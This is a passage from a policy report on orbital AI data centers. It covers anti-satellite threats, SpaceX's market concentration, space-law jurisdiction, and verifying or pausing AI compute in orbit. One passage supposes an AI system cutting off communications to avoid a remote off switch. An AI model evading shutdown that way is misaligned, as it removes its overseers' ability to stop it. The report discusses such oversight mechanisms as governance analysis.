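| Nuclear explosion | One missile and one warhead | Many satellites at once | Likely retaliation |
| Close-approach spacecraft | A spacecraft, and fuel for each target | One satellite at a time | Slow to repeat thousands of times |
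| Microwave beam from the ground | High to build, low per use | Electronics of satellites in range | Unproven against a large constellation |
| Jamming | Low | Interrupted service | Local and temporary |

China, Russia, India and the United States have demonstrated missiles that can destroy satellites in low orbit, according to Werner's *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* (2026). China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with such a missile in 2007, and the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says the weapon has since become operational. Tests by the four countries have created 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026). The United States promised in 2022 to stop destructive tests of these missiles, but Forethought says wider arms control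 talks have mostly stalled.

A nuclear explosion in space would destroy nearby satellites. It could also fill a region around the Earth with charged particles that would slowly ruin other satellites passing through it. Charged particles from Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in 1962, damaged several satellites. The US and its allies worry that Russia might put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. CSIS's *Space Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) found no public information about how close Russia was to doing so.

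A spacecraft that gets close to a satellite can attack it without creating debris or radiation. In 2022, China's Shijian-21 docked with a dead navigation satellite and towed it out of the way. The same maneuver could turn a data center's solar panels away from the Sun, which would shut the data center down but leave it intact.

Jamming is the cheapest method and the only one recently used in war against a large constellation. Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX largely restored service with software that switched frequencies. Iran's jamming in 2026 was more sophisticated, and Forethought says it pushed data losses above 80%. SpaceX reduced the losses to about 10% in some areas but didn't fully restore service. An orbital data center should be less exposed, because its customers can use ordinary internet cables to reach a ground station in another country. A jammer can block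 radio signals in one region, but an attacker would have to jam many ground stations to cut off a whole constellation.

### Do constellations favor the defender?

According to Forethought, defenders of a large constellation appear to have the advantage, because an attacker has to maneuver toward each satellite while the defender launches replacements in batches. It adds that the size of this advantage depends on how much the attacker is willing to invest.

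The claim holds for missiles. In Forethought's middle cost scenario, a satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing costs about $3.9 million, including $3.1 million for the computers. If a missile costs $20 million, the attacker spends five times as much as the defender loses. Destroying a full gigawatt of computing would take $166 billion of missiles, while the satellites lost would be worth $32 billion.

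The cost argument fails for large satellites. At the same cost per watt, one of Starcloud's proposed 40-megawatt modules would be worth about $1.3 billion, or 65 times the price of the missile. Google proposes tight formations for training, with 81 satellites within a kilometer of each other. These designs are the best suited to training but also the easiest to attack, because fragments from one satellite could endanger all the others.

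A reusable weapon would shift the advantage toward the attacker, even against small satellites. Werner reports that Ron Lerch of the US Space Force described technologies meant to disrupt whole constellations in low orbit, including a ground-based high-power microwave weapon that appeared in a recent Chinese research paper. "It is difficult to imagine a commercial application for that technology," Lerch said. Describing a weapon in a research paper is far from building a working one. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, a Starship could carry about 30 replacement satellites, so two launches a week would replace 60. An attacker with a working reusable weapon could keep up with that by disabling nine satellites a day, without buying a new missile each time.

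The defender's ability to replace satellites also depends on a few sites on the ground. SpaceX plans to build its AI satellites at one factory and launches Starship from one site in Texas, with others to follow in Florida and Louisiana. An enemy at war with the United States could attack those sites, though that would be a far more serious step than disabling a satellite.

Data centers on Earth aren't safe either. The Lowy Institute points to drone attacks on data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during Iran's conflict with the US and Israel. Drones cost far less than anti-satellite missiles and many more groups can get them, so orbit may be safer from militias and smaller countries. But Forethought is probably right that data centers are safer from China or Russia on the ground, where operators can repair damage and put the most important machines behind thick walls.

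Politics also affects the likelihood of an attack. Destroying satellites kills nobody directly, which could make an attack easier to order. But the Lowy Institute warns that the debris could disrupt weather forecasting, navigation and communications for countries outside the conflict, and that a government might mistake an accident for an attack. It wants countries to settle the wartime legal status of orbital data centers before anyone deploys them, so that a data center serving civilians isn't treated like one that helps aim weapons.

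### One company with the rockets and the models

Forethought worries about concentrated power because SpaceX both launches rockets and develops AI. If orbit became the cheapest place to run AI, SpaceX could overcharge rival labs, delay their launches, or refuse to launch for them.

Starlink's main rivals in satellite internet, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already rely on launches by SpaceX, which owns Starlink, according to Tokos (2026), *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*. Tokos also notes that Anthropic has expressed interest in orbital data centers through a partnership with SpaceX, and that Google has been in talks with the company. She wants US agencies to form a joint task force and take anticompetitive behavior in the space industry seriously. Her employer, the Brookings Institution, discloses that it receives donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all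 compete with parts of SpaceX's business.

A lab that rented SpaceX's satellites would also put its model weights on machines that a competitor built and controls. Labs already run models in rivals' data centers on Earth and protect them with encryption and contracts. On the ground, though, a worried customer can send its own inspectors or switch providers.

The best argument against this worry is that labs can stay on the ground. In Forethought's middle cost scenario, a lab that SpaceX turned away would pay 5% more to build on Earth with solar power and gas, and in the most optimistic scenario it would pay 21% more. These extra costs would put the lab at a real disadvantage but give SpaceX little control over it. SpaceX would have much more power if good sites on Earth ran out, because a lab it refused might then have no affordable alternative.

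Rival rockets offer American labs little protection before the 2030s, but the US government has direct power over SpaceX. SpaceX needs permission for far more Starship launches than the current cap allows, and the government could require fair access for other companies in return. So far it has asked for little. The Starmind license includes limits on radio frequencies, protections against interference and deadlines, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. But Canales notes that SpaceX didn't have to post a bond, which a company forfeits if it fails to build what it promised. The government also depends on SpaceX to launch astronauts and military satellites, so grounding the company's rockets would harm the government too.

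Government control could itself become too concentrated. In *Escape Velocity*, Leicht (2026) points out that the town, state and country around a data center on Earth have some leverage over it. In orbit, most of that leverage would pass to the federal agencies that license launches and radio links, and to the few places with launch sites. One is Starbase, Texas, a town of about 500 residents whose mayor is a SpaceX executive. The voters who restricted data centers in November 2026 would have no similar vote on satellites.

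Other countries would lose leverage too. Leicht has argued that middle-sized powers should host American data centers in return for lasting access to AI. He thinks they may have only a few years to make those deals before orbit becomes an alternative. Some of them could build launch sites instead. Rockets bound for a sun-synchronous orbit need a clear path north or south over the ocean, which Norway, Sweden, Scotland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all have.

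### Which country's law applies

Forethought suggests that AI developers might exploit "jurisdictional ambiguities" in orbit. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) goes further and says that computers enter a legal vacuum when they leave the atmosphere.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of space as territory, but under Article VIII, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit. Article VI makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and continually supervise it. A satellite on the US register is subject to American law, and a court can fine SpaceX, seize its property on Earth or order its staff to switch the satellite off.

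The JURIST commentary, which also appears as CounterVortex's *Orbital Data Centers in Legal Vacuum* (2026), argues that Article VI worked for simple hardware but creates a "Jurisdictional Mirage" for data. The argument has some merit, since a German hospital's records might travel through satellites registered in two countries and be processed on a third. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) notes that existing rules assume fixed servers on the ground, so the fastest satellite for a job may be one the law doesn't allow. It proposes turning legal restrictions into rules that software can read, so that the network sends each job only to permitted satellites. LaRivee and Petit (2026), in *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, ask who owns data once it leaves Earth.

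The European Union restricts exports of personal data according to the privacy laws of the destination. Project DISCO asks whether the EU would treat the country that licensed a satellite as the destination for data sent there. It also notes that the US licenses launches, radio frequencies and cameras in orbit, but has no specific rules for AI data centers there. The Outer Space Treaty requires the US to supervise them but doesn't specify what it should check.

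A company might also look for a more lenient country, as shipowners do when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia. Space law makes this harder. Only a country that launches a satellite, pays for its launch or provides the launch site can register it, and that country is liable for damage the satellite causes. A company could still set up in a permissive country that arranged for the launch and registered the satellite. But if the rocket left from Texas, the US would share the liability and could refuse permission to launch. Avoiding strict rules would be much easier if a permissive country had its own cheap rockets.

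Enforcement is the harder problem. Leicht accepts that American law would still apply to American satellites, but argues that officials would have few practical ways to intervene. On Earth, police can enter a data center or a utility can cut its power. If a company ignored a court order, or lost control of an AI system running on its satellites, the government might have to choose between waiting and shooting down the satellites.

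Leicht proposes requiring a remote off switch before launch, perhaps a dead man's switch. The computers would run only while they kept receiving signed messages from the ground. This would work even if an AI system cut off communications, provided the system couldn't alter the switch. But an enemy could then shut down the constellation by jamming the messages, so the satellites would need to be able to run for days without one. Whoever held the signing key could also turn off much of the world's AI. Leicht recognizes this danger and wants governments to decide who controls the switch well before they need it.

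### Limiting or pausing AI

On Forethought's podcast, Parrack and his colleague Tom Davidson discussed how concentration of power, US–China competition and the possibility of pausing AI would change if SpaceX were the only company able to launch enough computers. Some researchers want governments to agree to limit AI development, and such limits usually depend on finding and inspecting computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes capping the total number of calculations used to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could locate AI computers, check that known ones aren't carrying out a large training run, and confirm that safety tests of a model are genuine.

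The computers would be easier to locate in orbit than on the ground. A company can hide chips in a warehouse, but many countries can track a satellite with hundreds of square meters of solar panels. The panels' area limits how much power the computers can use, and a sensitive infrared telescope might measure how much heat they give off. The main way to hide computing would be to put AI chips in communications satellites. SpaceX wants 100,000 Starlink V3s in orbit, and 10 kilowatts of hidden computing on each would add up to a gigawatt.

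Checking what the computers are doing would be harder. National Law Review says that every major framework for governing AI assumes that somebody can audit the system, and that nobody can inspect hardware in orbit. It recommends certifying the machines before launch and using remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report of the software it is running. Inspectors would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chip, and they couldn't inspect it again after launch.

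The slow links between satellites might make up for some of this. Training a very large model takes many satellites with fast connections, and Google's design places them in a tight formation that anyone with a good telescope or radar could recognize. How much this helps depends on where the limit on training computation is set. By van Berkel's assumptions about chips, one rack-sized satellite does about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so it would take almost 13 years to reach 10²⁶ calculations but 46 days to reach 10²⁴. Under the lower limit, inspectors would therefore have to watch every satellite. Training methods that need less communication between satellites would weaken the safeguard for the higher limit as well.

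A pause on building AI data centers would also have to cover orbit explicitly. The Space Review (2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 to halt construction of AI data centers until the US has strong national safeguards. If a law like this applied only to data centers on the ground, it would give companies a new reason to launch them into orbit.

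Governments could more easily stop a constellation from growing than stop data center construction on the ground, because launch sites are few and every launch is visible. Shrinking a constellation would take longer. If satellites last five years, chips fail at 9% a year and the operator has been launching at a steady rate, a ban on launches would remove 24% of the computing capacity in the first year and 46% within two years. That might be fast enough for an agreement to reduce computing gradually, but it would be too slow in an emergency.

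Leicht reluctantly suggests that countries build many anti-satellite weapons for use in emergencies. He argues that a government might hold back from a reckless AI project if rivals could destroy the computers, and that satellites make good targets because nobody can hide them in a bunker. He admits that the weapons are imprecise and risk escalating a conflict, and that deploying them widely might end orbital computing.

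This is hard to reconcile with Forethought's view that constellations favor the defender. An attacker can destroy a few satellites with missiles, or perhaps thousands with debris, but has no proven way to disable one company's thousands of satellites while sparing everyone else's. So the threat is much more credible against a small training formation than against a large constellation that answers customers' requests.

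The threat of debris also affects the US and China differently. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, says that China is developing its Three-Body constellation as part of a broader military and intelligence strategy and is building ground stations in Africa, South America and elsewhere. It recommends modernizing US regulations to secure an American advantage. But if the US moved far ahead in orbit, China would have less to lose from debris and more reason to threaten it. China's plan for 200,000 satellites of its own would give it a reason to keep those orbits usable. China also dominates solar panel manufacturing, so it could slow an American buildout without an attack, by restricting exports.

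Both governments would probably find it easier to accept limits on orbital computing now than in the 2030s, because neither has a large constellation to give up yet.
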